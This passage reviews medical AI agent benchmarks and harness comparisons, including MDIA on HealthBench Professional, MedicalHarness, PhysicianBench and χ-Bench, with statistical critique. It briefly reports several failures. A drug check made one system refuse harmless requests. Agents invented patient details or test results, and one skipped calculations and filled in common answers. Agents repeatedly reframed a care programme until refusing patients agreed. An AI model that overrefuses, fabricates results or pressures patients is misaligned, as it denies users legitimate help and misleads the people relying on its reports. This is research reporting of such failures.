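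Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that passing on the whole conversation raised the score by 5.0 points with Gemini as the grader and 6.3 with GPT-5.4, and they write that the agent did not change. But those figures compare versions 1.0.36 and 1.0.40, and the reasoning model changed between them. From version 1.0.39 to 1.0.40, which used the same reasoning model, the score rose by 6.6 points with Gemini and 7.9 with GPT-5.4. Only 22% of the cases could benefit, so an overall rise of 6.6 points means that those cases gained about 30 points on average.

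Cruz and Rey-Blanco did not find out whether OpenAI's tests included the earlier messages. The tests probably did, because physicians wrote the rubrics for a reply to the whole conversation. If so, the correction only removed a disadvantage that TietAI had given its own system. If OpenAI used only the last message, ChatGPT for Clinicians could score higher than 59.0 with the full conversation, and MDIA's lead might disappear.

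#### How much the extra agents contributed

Whether the specialist agents helped is much less clear. Cruz and Rey-Blanco discovered that every test up to version 1.0.41 had run only the intake agent. The router, specialists and verifier first ran in version 1.0.50. With all of them running, the score rose by only 0.3 points when graded by Gemini and 3.9 when graded by GPT-5.4, and some of that gain may be due to the new search instructions. Yet Cruz and Rey-Blanco credit specialist routing with 3.1 points in an earlier version of the system, although they report that it was not running then.

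A single agent given tools and the whole conversation had already scored 57.8, 14 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own. Most of MDIA's advantage therefore did not depend on dividing the work among several agents.

Software faults also lowered the score. In one run, MDIA returned an empty answer in 20 cases, and fixing the software reduced this to one. Cruz and Rey-Blanco estimate that the fixes recovered three to four points. Filling in the empty answers can explain only about two of those points, because 19 cases averaging 60 points each add 2.2 points to the mean over 525 cases.

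#### A safety check that did harm

The drug check shows how a sensible precaution can make a system worse. TietAI designed it for documents that a patient might act on. Suppose a clinician asks for a translated leaflet that recommends loperamide, a drug for diarrhoea, to a patient with a fever. Loperamide can be dangerous if an infection is causing the diarrhoea, so MDIA should add a warning or refuse.

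When the developers applied the check to every request, the score fell by 13.8 points. MDIA began to refuse harmless requests that mentioned a drug, including educational questions and requests for help answering medical misinformation. The developers then limited the check to prescriptions, discharge instructions and similar documents.

The drop of 13.8 points comes from a trial on 50 cases, where the standard error is about seven points, so the true effect could be much smaller. The same project also tested a fixed template for requests with little detail, which appeared to gain 3.4 points on 50 cases but lost more than two on the full set.

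#### Two graders, two results

The choice of grader changed MDIA's score by up to 9.7 points, almost as much as OpenAI's workspace changed GPT-5.4's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave every version a higher score than GPT-5.4 did. It may favour answers from its own model family, or it may be more lenient in general. Having both graders score answers from bare GPT-5.4 and from ChatGPT for Clinicians would help separate these explanations.

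The graders also scored the last change differently. Version 1.0.53 cut the average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score rose by 1.1 points when GPT-5.4 graded the answers but fell by 1.9 when Gemini did. Under the length rule, a cut of that size should have added about 4.7 points, so the answers must have lost roughly 3.6 points for content in GPT-5.4's grading. This suggests that the shorter answers left out some clinical content, although Cruz and Rey-Blanco argue that they kept it.

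### Reading a changed chart

HealthBench Professional measures the quality of a reply, but not whether the reply would change if the patient were different. Turk (2026) tested this in *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents* by altering patients' charts. The 224 original cases came from tumour boards, meetings where cancer specialists agree on a treatment.

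For example, a chart might record that a surgeon removed a woman's tumour, and a model might recommend chemotherapy after the operation. Turk's program deletes the operation from the chart and queries the model again. The advice should now assume that she still has the tumour. An answer scores 1 if the recommendation changes correctly, 0.5 if the model mentions the difference but keeps its advice, and 0 if nothing changes. Turk calls the average the Causal Sensitivity Score.

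Six models took this test without tools and then as agents that could read the chart one section at a time. On 100 changes to a patient's surgical history, five models did better with the tool:

| Model | Change with the chart tool (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.3 |
| GPT-5 | +17.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +12.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | +6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0 |

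GPT-5.4 scored 5.0 both times. It read the same kinds of chart sections about as often as the other models did, so a failure to look probably doesn't explain the result. The tool helped it on nine of the 100 changes, but losses elsewhere cancelled the gain. The same model gained 10.9 points from OpenAI's workspace, a much more complex harness tested on a different task.

Turk suggests that GPT-5.4 responds less to new facts about a patient, but flaws in the altered charts are another possible explanation. Deleting an operation from one part of a chart often leaves traces elsewhere, such as a follow-up visit or a pathology report. Medical reviewers judged 29 of the 49 surgical changes they examined to be medically incoherent. A careful doctor might assume that someone had forgotten to record the operation and keep the original advice, but would score zero for doing so. Turk found that all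 the models still did poorly on the coherent cases, so faulty charts do not explain all the failures.

The two setups also differed in how the model read the patient's documents, which typically ran to about 80,000 characters. Without the tool, a model first summarized them and then made its recommendations from the summary. If the summary left out the operation, the model could not consider it when making recommendations. An agent that read the original sections avoided this loss. The gains may therefore come partly from replacing a poor summary with the original text, which is an advantage of a harness but not evidence of better clinical judgement.

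Even the best agent scored only 27.3 out of 100.

### When both versions have the same tools

The comparisons so far changed the available information and the surrounding software at the same time. *MedHarnessBench* (Tang and Wang, 2026) kept the tools constant. It tested eight agents, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 342 tasks from three existing benchmarks. The tasks involved working in patient records, completing administrative forms, and using image-analysis and other medical tools.

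Each agent worked once with its usual interface and once with MedHarness, which tracks progress, helps the agent recover from errors, verifies actions and enforces permissions. The instructions, tools and computing budget were the same both times. If an agent orders a blood test, for instance, a harness of this kind can check that the order has reached the record before it lets the agent finish.

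Eight agents and three benchmarks gave 24 comparisons. MedHarness improved the rate of completed tasks, counting three attempts per task, in 19 of them and the score for intermediate steps in 22. So a harness can help even when it gives the model no new source of information. These counts do not show how large the improvements were, and the 24 results are not independent, because the same agents and tasks recur. Tang and Wang also designed the harness and the evaluation. MedHarness is only one design, and Wang and colleagues ran every model in their study under several harnesses to see how much the choice matters.

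### Harnesses around the models of 2025

Three earlier studies tested models that are now well over a year old. Their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the studies show which parts of a harness helped.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. *Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MedAgentsBench, a set of 862 hard multiple-choice questions unrelated to the similarly named MedAgentBench. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (Liu, Carrero and colleagues, 2026) tested Manus, a commercial general-purpose agent, and OpenManus, an open-source version. OpenManus ran on Meta's Llama 4, so the study could compare it with that model alone.

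| Base model | Test | Model alone | Model in a harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Journal cases | 78.6% | 81.9% with one simulated panel, 85.5% with several |
| o3-mini | MedAgentsBench | 27.8% | 35.1% with a group of agents |
| GPT-4o mini | MedAgentsBench | 11.0% | 20.1% with automatically improved prompts |
| Llama 4 | MedAgentsBench | 23.2% | 30.3% in OpenManus |
| Llama 4 | Simulated patients | 51.4% | 48.1% in standard OpenManus, 60.3% in a customized version |

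#### Microsoft's simulated panel

In Microsoft's test, the model starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must ask questions or order tests to learn more. A second model, which has the full case, releases only the findings the first requests. The orchestrator makes one model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for contradictory evidence, one objects to wasteful tests, and one checks the work for mistakes.

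In the baseline, o3 could already ask questions and order the same tests, so the comparison measured the effect of organizing its reasoning. With one panel, o3's accuracy rose by 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, but the average cost of tests fell by 40%, from $7,850 to $4,735 per patient. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. By itself, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer first and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

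Running several panels and choosing the best diagnosis raised accuracy significantly, but the tests then cost almost as much as those o3 ordered on its own. The orchestrator raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points across models from several companies, and weaker models gained more.

Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases until they had finished the design. The orchestrator's advantage held on those cases, so overfitting is less of a concern than it is for MDIA. Doctors averaged 20% on the same 56 cases, but they were generalists working outside their usual fields and were not allowed to use search engines or textbooks. Every patient was seriously ill, so the test could not show how often the system would diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

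#### Discussion without clinical tools

Shao and colleagues tested harnesses that made models reason in steps, criticize their answers or discuss a question among several simulated experts. The harnesses had no patient records, calculators or literature search. The best combination, o3-mini with a framework called MDAgents, gained 7.3 points. Asking o3-mini to reason step by step already gained 4.9 points, so the discussion added only 2.4 more, at a higher cost.

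Changing the model was often cheaper than improving the harness. GPT-4o scored between 25% and 30% in various agent frameworks, while o3-mini without a framework scored 27.8% at a tenth of the cost or less.

Shao and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of the tested models had answered correctly, which may have exaggerated the gains. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and researchers keep only the 50 it gets wrong. Its recorded score on those is zero, but a second attempt would score about 50% without any improvement in the model. The effect would be much weaker in the study because the selection used results from several models, but it still favours any method that gives a model another try.

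#### Manus and OpenManus

Standard OpenManus did slightly worse than Llama 4 alone on the simulated patients. Adding instructions to act as a physician's assistant raised its accuracy from 48.1% to 56.5%, and also encouraging it to use tools raised accuracy to 60.3%. The instructions helped more than the extra tool use, even though the final version searched the web about ten times per patient. That version scored 8.9 points higher than Llama 4 alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

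OpenManus achieved a significant gain on MedAgentsBench but used about 100 times as many tokens as Llama 4. The commercial Manus system scored only 16.1% on the same benchmark. Its base model's answers are not available, so this score does not show whether the harness helped or hurt.

Liu and colleagues also found that agents invented details patients had not given them, or results of tests the agents had not ordered. Even in the customized version with tools, these inventions influenced the diagnosis in 36% of the simulated consultations based on exam questions. Accuracy was no lower in those consultations, possibly because a false assumption sometimes led the agent to ask more questions.

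When the study appeared in February 2026, Llama 4 was already behind the best models. The baselines also had problems. GPT-4.1 scored 1.4% on the simulated patients, far below what its exam results would suggest. On a related set of illustrated cases, it failed to give a diagnosis more than 90% of the time. A harness could have produced a very large gain just by making it commit to an answer.

### The median gain of 53 points

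*AI Agents in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of 20 studies, reports a far larger improvement, a median of 53 percentage points among studies of a single agent with tools. Every agent system in the review was more accurate than its base model. Cruz and Rey-Blanco cite the 53-point figure as evidence that agents greatly outperform bare prompts.

A gain that large is possible only if the base model scores 47% or lower, so it cannot occur on a test where the model already does well. The review reports that agents were especially effective at medication dosing and evidence retrieval. On such tasks, a model without tools may lack information it needs to answer, as Kimi K2.6 did in the hospital-document test. Gorenshtein and colleagues conclude that agents are "opening previously inaccessible domains."

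A third test condition would show how much of such a gain comes from access to information. Suppose a bare model answers 20% of dosing questions correctly, an agent answers 73%, and the bare model answers 65% in the third condition, where someone pastes the patient's weight, kidney results and drug label into the prompt. Then 45 of the 53 points came from having the information, and the other eight came from something else in the harness, such as the calculator or a final check. Both gains matter to a hospital, but only the eight points reflect better use of the same information.

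The review did not pool the results statistically because the studies measured such different things. Several also used artificial data. Agents did better in every study, which suggests some selection, since researchers who build an agent are more likely to publish when it does better. In other experiments, GPT-5 did worse with optional drug tools, and standard OpenManus scored below Llama 4.

The review covers papers published up to August 2025, so it includes none of the 2026 models. Those models are unlikely to gain as much on tests such as HealthBench Professional. GPT-5.4 started at 48.1 there, so a 53-point gain would have taken it past the maximum score of 100.

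## The same model in different harnesses

A clinical harness can add ten points or more to a model's score, so a model should also score differently in two harnesses that handle tools, memory and stopping differently. Wang and colleagues tested this in *MedicalHarness*, published in October 2026, by running every model in every harness on the same medical tasks.

### Five models, five harnesses and 107 tasks

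The tasks belong to four environments. The last column gives the highest average score of any model-harness pairing, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Environment | Tasks | What the agent has to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedTool | 32 | Choose the right clinical calculators, find their inputs in a patient database and compute the results | 0.16 |
| MedMemory | 23 | Answer a question about a fact buried in 70 to 100 past consultations | 0.86 |
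| MedPlanning | 28 | Complete a data job, such as listing every clinical trial a patient could join | 0.10 |
| MedWeb | 24 | Handle an insurance denial or similar case in a browser, across hospital and insurer websites | 0.47 |

MedTool gives partial credit, and the other three count each task as passed or failed.

The five models were Gemma 4, Qwen3.6, GPT-OSS-120B, Nemotron 3.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash, all open-weight models with 26 to 120 billion parameters. The harnesses were Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and three other general-purpose agents, OpenClaw, Hermes and ZeroClaw. Each pairing of model and harness attempted all 107 tasks three times, for a total of 8,025 runs. All the models ran on the same server setup with a one-hour limit per task.

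Wang and colleagues picked 107 tasks that exercised particular abilities from 2,293 in existing benchmarks, which gives the harness more influence than it would have on an exam question. For example, nobody could answer the 23 MedMemory questions without the patient's history, and searching the whole chart was enough for only four of them. But the team also fixed some default settings, so the harnesses probably differed less than they would have as downloaded. ZeroClaw, for instance, stopped offering tools after about 11 rounds of use until the team raised the limit to 200.

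### How much of the variation comes from the harness

Wang and colleagues treat each average score as a sum of five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run difference

The model effect is the difference between a model's average across all harnesses and the overall mean. The harness effect is the difference between a harness's average across all models and that same mean. The interaction is how much better or worse a particular pairing of model and harness does than expected from those two effects. The run-to-run difference is how far one run is from the average for its pairing.

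In an invented case, two models run in two harnesses, and repeated runs always give the same score.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Harness's average | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.7 |

Model A is 0.1 below the overall mean and harness 1 is 0.05 below it, so their effects predict a score of 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55 for the pair. The actual score is 0.5, which makes the interaction −0.05. The other three pairings have interactions of the same size, because harness 2 helps only Model A. Squaring each effect and adding over the four pairings gives the shares:

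```
model         4 × 0.10² = 0.04    67%
harness       4 × 0.05² = 0.01    17%
interaction   4 × 0.05² = 0.01    17%
total                     0.06
```

The shares depend on which models are compared. If Model B had scored 0.6 in both harnesses, the two models would have had the same average, so the model share would have been zero. The harness and the interaction would each have accounted for half of the variation, even with Model A's scores unchanged.

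The real shares were:

| | MedTool | MedMemory | MedPlanning | MedWeb | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 73% | 47% | 36% | 73% | 58% |
| Harness | 5% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 12% |
| Interaction | 10% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 12% |
| Run-to-run | 12% | 13% | 40% | 8% | 18% |

Wang and colleagues add the harness and interaction shares together and attribute about a quarter of the variation to the choice of harness. The true figure is probably lower, because each pairing's average comes from only three runs and the formula counts some of the remaining chance variation as interaction. In a design of this size, the interaction share expected from chance alone is about a third of the run-to-run share, which accounts for 6 of the interaction share's 12 percentage points. The same correction takes between one and two points off the harness share, leaving about 17% for the two together.

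The harness's share of the variance could be much larger with a different set of models. When the calculation included only Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS-120B, the harness mattered more than the model on MedMemory. In programming, Zhang and colleagues compared three frontier models and found 7.8 times as much variance between versions of one harness as between the models.

No harness was best for every model and environment. On MedTool, for instance, Hermes scored highest with three of the models, Claude Code with GPT-OSS-120B, and Codex with Nemotron. Five models and four environments make 20 combinations, and the best harness's lead was clearly larger than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks in only two of them. In both, the best harness was Claude Code and the model was GPT-OSS-120B. That model, made by OpenAI, completed 26% of the MedWeb tasks in Claude Code and none in Codex, OpenAI's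 own harness.

### Answers that never arrived

Many low scores came from runs that ended without an answer. On MedTool and MedMemory, Wang and colleagues measured how often each harness produced a scorable answer, and how good the answers were in the cases that all five harnesses had answered. In nine of the ten combinations of model and environment, the harnesses differed more in how often they answered than in answer quality.

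On MedMemory, for example, Gemma 4 produced an answer in 57% to 91% of its runs, depending on the harness. On the questions it answered in all five harnesses, its accuracy varied only from 87% to 90%. A model that is right 88% of the time when it answers would score about 50% overall if it answered 57% of the questions, and 80% if it answered 91%. Gemma's actual scores ranged from 49% to 78%.

The cases that every harness answered are probably easier than average, so this comparison may hide differences in quality on harder cases. When Wang and colleagues used all the answers instead, the answer rate was the larger factor in seven of the ten combinations.

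Answering more often helped much less on calculations, because most of the answers were wrong. With Qwen3.6 on MedTool, the answer rate ranged from 46% to 100%, while the score ranged only from 0.08 to 0.13.

The tasks required agents to write their answers to a file, but 17% of MedMemory answers appeared only in the agent's final message. Wang and colleagues scored those answers too. If they had scored only the files, Nemotron's scores would have fallen from 55–71% to 20–43%, even though the model had given the same answers.

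### Switching off one part at a time

Whole harnesses differ in so many ways that comparing them doesn't show which part affects the results. Wang and colleagues therefore built a simple harness, MH-Lab, with three parts that they could switch off separately. The first summarizes older steps when the history becomes too long for the model's input. The second includes a written plan in that input on every turn. The third lists all the tools directly. When this third part is off, the model must search for a tool and then run it through a separate command.

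Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS-120B ran with all three parts on, and then with one part off at a time. The table shows the change in score.

| Part switched off | Model | MedTool | MedMemory | MedPlanning | MedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Qwen3.6 | +0.01 | −0.12* | −0.04 | −0.39* |
| Summaries | GPT-OSS-120B | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.02 | −0.17* |
| Plan | Qwen3.6 | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
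| Plan | GPT-OSS-120B | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.18* |
| Direct tool list | Qwen3.6 | 0.00 | −0.14* | +0.01 | 0.00 |
| Direct tool list | GPT-OSS-120B | −0.04* | −0.06 | −0.04 | −0.15* |

*The 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

Summaries mattered most in the browser, where every page adds to the history. Without them, Qwen3.6 exceeded its input limit in 67 of its 72 MedWeb runs, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. But Wang and colleagues had limited input in MH-Lab to 65,536 tokens, a quarter of what Qwen3.6 could take in the main study, so that summaries would be needed. With the models' normal limits, the harnesses summarized in only 2% to 5% of runs, so removing summaries could not lower the success rate by 39 percentage points.

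GPT-OSS-120B stopped sooner without the plan, and its typical MedWeb run fell from about 176 turns to 63. Qwen3.6 did equally well on MedWeb without a plan, but on MedTool it failed to produce a valid answer file in 47 of 96 runs, up from 24 with the plan.

Hiding the tools caused a more avoidable failure. The models usually found the right tool but then called it by name instead of through the required command, so the harness rejected the call. This happened in 95 of Qwen3.6's 96 MedTool runs, which used three times as many tokens and scored the same. On MedMemory, Qwen3.6 used more than twice as many tokens and its score fell by 14 points.

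Hermes also makes models find tools through a search, which reduced browser use by both Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS-120B. When Wang and colleagues turned that feature off, Qwen3.6 completed six of 12 browser tasks instead of two. GPT-OSS-120B used the browser in all 24 of its runs, up from three, but still completed none of the tasks.

### Larger models on medical tasks

All five models in the study were much less capable than the frontier models of late 2026. A stronger model may recover from a rejected call or remember to file its answer, leaving the harness less to correct. Only the 23 MedMemory tasks were ordinary question answering, and the rest required the agent to calculate, compile or change something. The study also had no bare-prompt condition across its tasks. It therefore shows how much harnesses differ, but not how much any of them would add to a frontier model's answer to a clinical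 question.

Results for frontier models often don't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models on 75 tasks with medical images and patient data. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 57.3%. But the Claude models ran only in Claude Code and the GPT models only in Codex, so part of the difference between the Claude and GPT models may be due to the harnesses.

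Tang and Wang, who built the medical harness MedHarness, ran GPT-5.5 in five setups on 20 tasks from each of three benchmarks. Each figure is the estimated chance that the model completes a task at least once in three attempts.

| Setup | Patient records | Images and other tools | Administrative forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's usual interface | 31% | 67% | 50% |
| MedHarness | 72% | 85% | 68% |
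| Claude Code | 28% | 17% | 55% |
| NeMo Guardrails | 43% | 69% | 20% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 25% | 54% | 36% |

The three general-purpose products beat the usual interface in only three of nine comparisons. This is some evidence that a strong model can do badly in software that doesn't suit the task.

The advantage of MedHarness is much less certain. It gained 41 points on these 20 patient-record tasks, but on all 100 tasks in that benchmark it raised GPT-5.5's score by only seven points, from 38% to 45%. On the full set of image and tool tasks, it lowered the score from 71% to 69%. MedHarness happened to do better on the small samples than on the full sets, and the other harnesses were not tested on the full sets.

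MedHarness also made results clearly worse in one case. On the administrative forms, GPT-5.4's chance of finishing a task fell from 27% to 11% with MedHarness, even though the model completed more of the intermediate steps (63% compared with 54%).

### Comparisons outside medicine

One of the largest effects in the controlled comparisons was on GAIA, a set of general questions that require web browsing and reading files. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* compared three harnesses using five models. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple loop that alternates between reasoning and acting, and 84% in a harness with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles.

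That 28-point gap leaves out runs stopped by a software fault, which made up nearly a fifth of Opus's runs in the better harness. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The simple loop also had different tools, with a web browser instead of a search function. Opus did about equally well in a third harness with the same tools as the best one, so the tools may explain much of the difference. The study did not find that stronger models were always less sensitive to the harness. For GPT-5.5, the gap was six points.

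A laboratory's own software is not always the best choice for its model. In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 office tasks that required a lot of reading, such as compiling an exam timetable from a course website and emails. It completed 34.0% of them in a simple loop but only 26.7% in Anthropic's Claude Agent framework. Each condition had 75 runs, so the drop amounts to five or six runs and could be due to chance. The framework encouraged the model to hand work to subagents, extra copies of itself that work on parts of a task. Opus sometimes failed to give them the tools they needed, then had to start again with less room left in its context window, and eventually made up some of the details. Another Anthropic feature, which lets the model write a program that calls the tools and returns only the result, raised the score to 49.3%.

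In programming, the differences in accuracy are usually smaller. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found differences of zero to eight points, most of them within the margin of error. The number of tokens per solved task differed about fortyfold. Some of that gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens, since the one with the lowest count reported only about 750 per turn, which is very little for an agent that has to reread its history.

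A harness comparison also needs to show how much results vary when the same model runs again in the same harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three programming harnesses and repeated many of the runs. On 45 hard tasks, switching the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks between pass and fail. Running the same harness again also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of the tasks in Claude Code, 37 in a minimal harness and 38 in OpenCode, an open-source product.

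Liu and Han did find real effects in particular pairings of model and harness. With one Qwen model, OpenCode scored eight to nine points below the other harnesses, probably because it did not let the model continue when a response reached the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above the minimal harness. Cost differences also depended on the model. On the hard tasks, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash, without solving significantly more tasks.

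A harness may matter most when it determines whether the model can reach the information it needs, which in medicine is often the patient's record. This could explain why the effects were small in programming and larger on GAIA and MedWeb. All three programming harnesses let the model run commands on the same files, so even the minimal one gave it access to everything it needed. The GAIA harnesses offered different ways to reach the web, and some of the MedWeb harnesses hid the browser.

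Chance can also produce a difference in medical test scores that looks like a real effect. When Wang and colleagues changed Hermes to remind the model to submit an answer, GPT-OSS-120B's score on the 23 MedMemory questions fell from 65% to 52%. The reminder prompted only four extra answers, all wrong, and could not have lowered the score. The whole drop came from differences between runs that arose before any reminder appeared.

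## Agents tested in simulated clinical workplaces

A doctor starting on a case has to find the facts in the record, work out what they mean, and then place an order, write a letter, or say that the record does not settle the matter. Several teams have built simulated hospitals and insurers' offices to test whether agents can do the same. MedAgentBench came first, but most of its tasks took one step, and they came from only ten templates. Tasks in the newer tests take dozens of steps, and even the best agents fail many of them. It is harder to establish how much of that failure reflects poor clinical work and how much reflects the way researchers run and score the tests.

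### One PhysicianBench task, from request to grading

In one PhysicianBench task, the agent takes the role of an endocrinologist, a specialist in hormones. A 69-year-old woman has written through the patient portal to report tiredness, little appetite, swings in blood pressure and a racing heart. She has adrenal insufficiency, meaning her adrenal glands make too little cortisol, and she takes hydrocortisone to replace it. The agent must establish the cause, judge whether her dose is adequate, and save a plan covering dose changes, tests and referrals.

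Treatment depends on the cause. In the primary form, the glands themselves have failed and usually also stop making aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt and blood pressure, so patients often need a second drug, fludrocortisone. In the secondary form, the glands lack a signal from the pituitary but still make aldosterone. Fludrocortisone is not indicated for these patients and can raise their blood pressure, lower their potassium and overload them with fluid.

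The agent has 14 tools. Nine search the record, four create prescriptions, test orders or referrals, appointments and messages, and one saves files. Claude Opus 4.6 made 44 tool calls on this task. It found the patient's diagnoses, medicines and laboratory results, and then a telephone note in which her condition was recorded as the secondary form, caused by steroid eye drops and opioids. It still diagnosed the primary form in its plan, because her level of the kidney enzyme renin was high, and recommended fludrocortisone. Two other facts it had already retrieved weakened the case for that diagnosis. Her aldosterone was not low, and she was taking valsartan, a blood pressure drug that can raise renin.

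Liu and colleagues grade each task through checkpoints, 670 in total, of four types. They use this run to show how an agent can fail at all four:

| Type of checkpoint | Number in the benchmark | Failure in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | 103 | Found the coded diagnosis but left it out of the plan |
| Clinical reasoning | 356 | Diagnosed the primary form instead of the secondary |
| Action execution | 112 | Named a cardiology referral but did not order it |
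| Documentation | 99 | Repeated the wrong diagnosis in the saved plan |

Scripts check whether the expected orders are in the record. For a calculated value, a language model extracts the agent's answer and a program compares it with the correct value. Language models also grade the reasoning and the notes against a rubric.

The failure over the referral is debatable. Liu and colleagues call the referral urgent, but the part of the plan they print suggests one only if her blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. A doctor might reasonably wait before ordering it. The agent would have failed the task anyway because its diagnosis was wrong.

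### Why most steps can succeed while half the tasks fail

At release, GPT-5.5 had the best score on PhysicianBench, completing 46% of the tasks on a single attempt. Over three attempts, it solved 57% of the tasks at least once and 28% every time, so about 29% were solved on some attempts but not others.

An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, and a task has 6.7 checkpoints on average. If an agent passes each one with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes about *p*^6.7 of the tasks:

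```
p = 0.95    0.95^6.7 ≈ 0.71
p = 0.90    0.90^6.7 ≈ 0.49
p = 0.80    0.80^6.7 ≈ 0.22
```

An agent that gets nine steps in ten right would therefore fail about half the tasks.

Results from newer models fit this fairly well. The *InclusionMed* collaboration reran PhysicianBench in the autumn of 2026, and the ten highest-ranked models in its index failed 912 of 6,700 checkpoints. They passed 86% but completed only 50% of the tasks. This is higher than the 38% the formula predicts because failures cluster, as when one wrong diagnosis also spoils the note. On average, the models missed just under two checkpoints per failed task.

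Agents failed clinical reasoning checkpoints about as often as other checkpoints. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck because it accounts for half of the failed checkpoints, but it also accounts for 53% of all checkpoints. Among the ten newer models, the median failure rate was 13% for reasoning, 17% for actions, 15% for documentation and 5% for retrieval.

Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 and found that outright wrong conclusions, like the one in the adrenal case, were rare. More often, an agent was broadly right but omitted a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. The most common action failure was writing the correct order in the note without entering it in the system. A doctor reading the note could correct that in seconds, but the patient would miss the test if nobody read it.

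### Insurance work and raw patient data

*χ-Bench* (also spelled CHI-Bench; Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the administrative side of US health care. In a third of the 75 tasks, the agent asks an insurer to approve a treatment, a process known as prior authorization. In another third, it decides such requests for the insurer, and in the rest it contacts patients and plans their long-term care. The agent has 87 tools across 20 simulated applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents, and it cannot undo a submitted step. The best of 30 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, completed 28.0% of the tasks on a single attempt and 18.7% on all three attempts.

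Office staff usually have a queue of cases, and agents did much worse with a queue than with single tasks. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 received all 25 tasks of one kind in a single session, they completed an average of 3.8%, compared with 21% and 24% when they received the tasks one at a time. In the sessions that the team inspected, the agents had a median of 21 cases open at once and finished few of them. In another test, one agent represented the clinic and a second represented the insurer. None of the 23 requests passed, although the clinic's agent had passed 30% of the same tasks alone. The two-agent test also had a stricter standard, because both agents had to pass every check.

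Chen and colleagues classified 5,886 failed runs. They attributed 35% to errors of medical or protocol judgement, 23% to the agent never taking a required final step, and 1% to the harness. The harness probably caused more than 1%, because another 11% were errors in calling tools, concentrated in one harness where a single malformed call can end the run, and about 7% were runs that reached the 30-minute limit. In 337 failures, the agent kept reframing a care programme until a patient who had refused it agreed. If the team had scored only whether patients enrolled, some of those runs might have counted as successes.

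The choice of grader affects the scores here too. A Claude model graded the written work in the main results. When GLM-5.2 regraded three of the systems, the leader, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 28.0% to 21.8% while GPT-5.5 stayed at 20.9%, so the gap between them shrank from 7.1 percentage points to 0.9.

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) covers similar work with 135 tasks on prior authorization, appeals against insurers' refusals and orders for medical equipment. Its agents operate the simulated screens of a record system, two insurers' websites and a fax system, whereas agents in χ-Bench call the applications directly. Screens are closer to what office staff use, but they add another way to fail, because an agent may understand the insurer's rule and still fill in the wrong field.

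HealthAgentBench tests how well agents work with raw data. Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research, a different team from the one behind PhysicianBench, give agents X-rays, CT or MRI scans, microscope slides or large databases, with minimal instructions and no prescribed method. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 43 of the 75 tasks, while the earlier Claude Opus 5 completed 24. Results vary widely by type of work. GPT-6 Astra passed all 11 tasks that required building a statistical model to predict patients' outcomes, and every agent passed at least seven of them. No agent passed more than three out of ten CT tasks or more than two MRI tasks. To pass a CT task, an agent must label every listed abnormality correctly.

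One task combined 51 questions about a patient database. Claude Opus 5 skipped 24 of the calculations and instead filled in the most common answers from the examples it had received. It answered 27 questions correctly, compared with 48 when the same questions were split into five smaller tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 answered all 51 correctly in both formats.

The team discarded any category in which every agent passed every task, so 57% is not an estimate of how much clinical data work agents can do. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) lists a larger version of the benchmark, with 54 tasks, and scores on that version are not comparable with these.

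### Answers that the record cannot support

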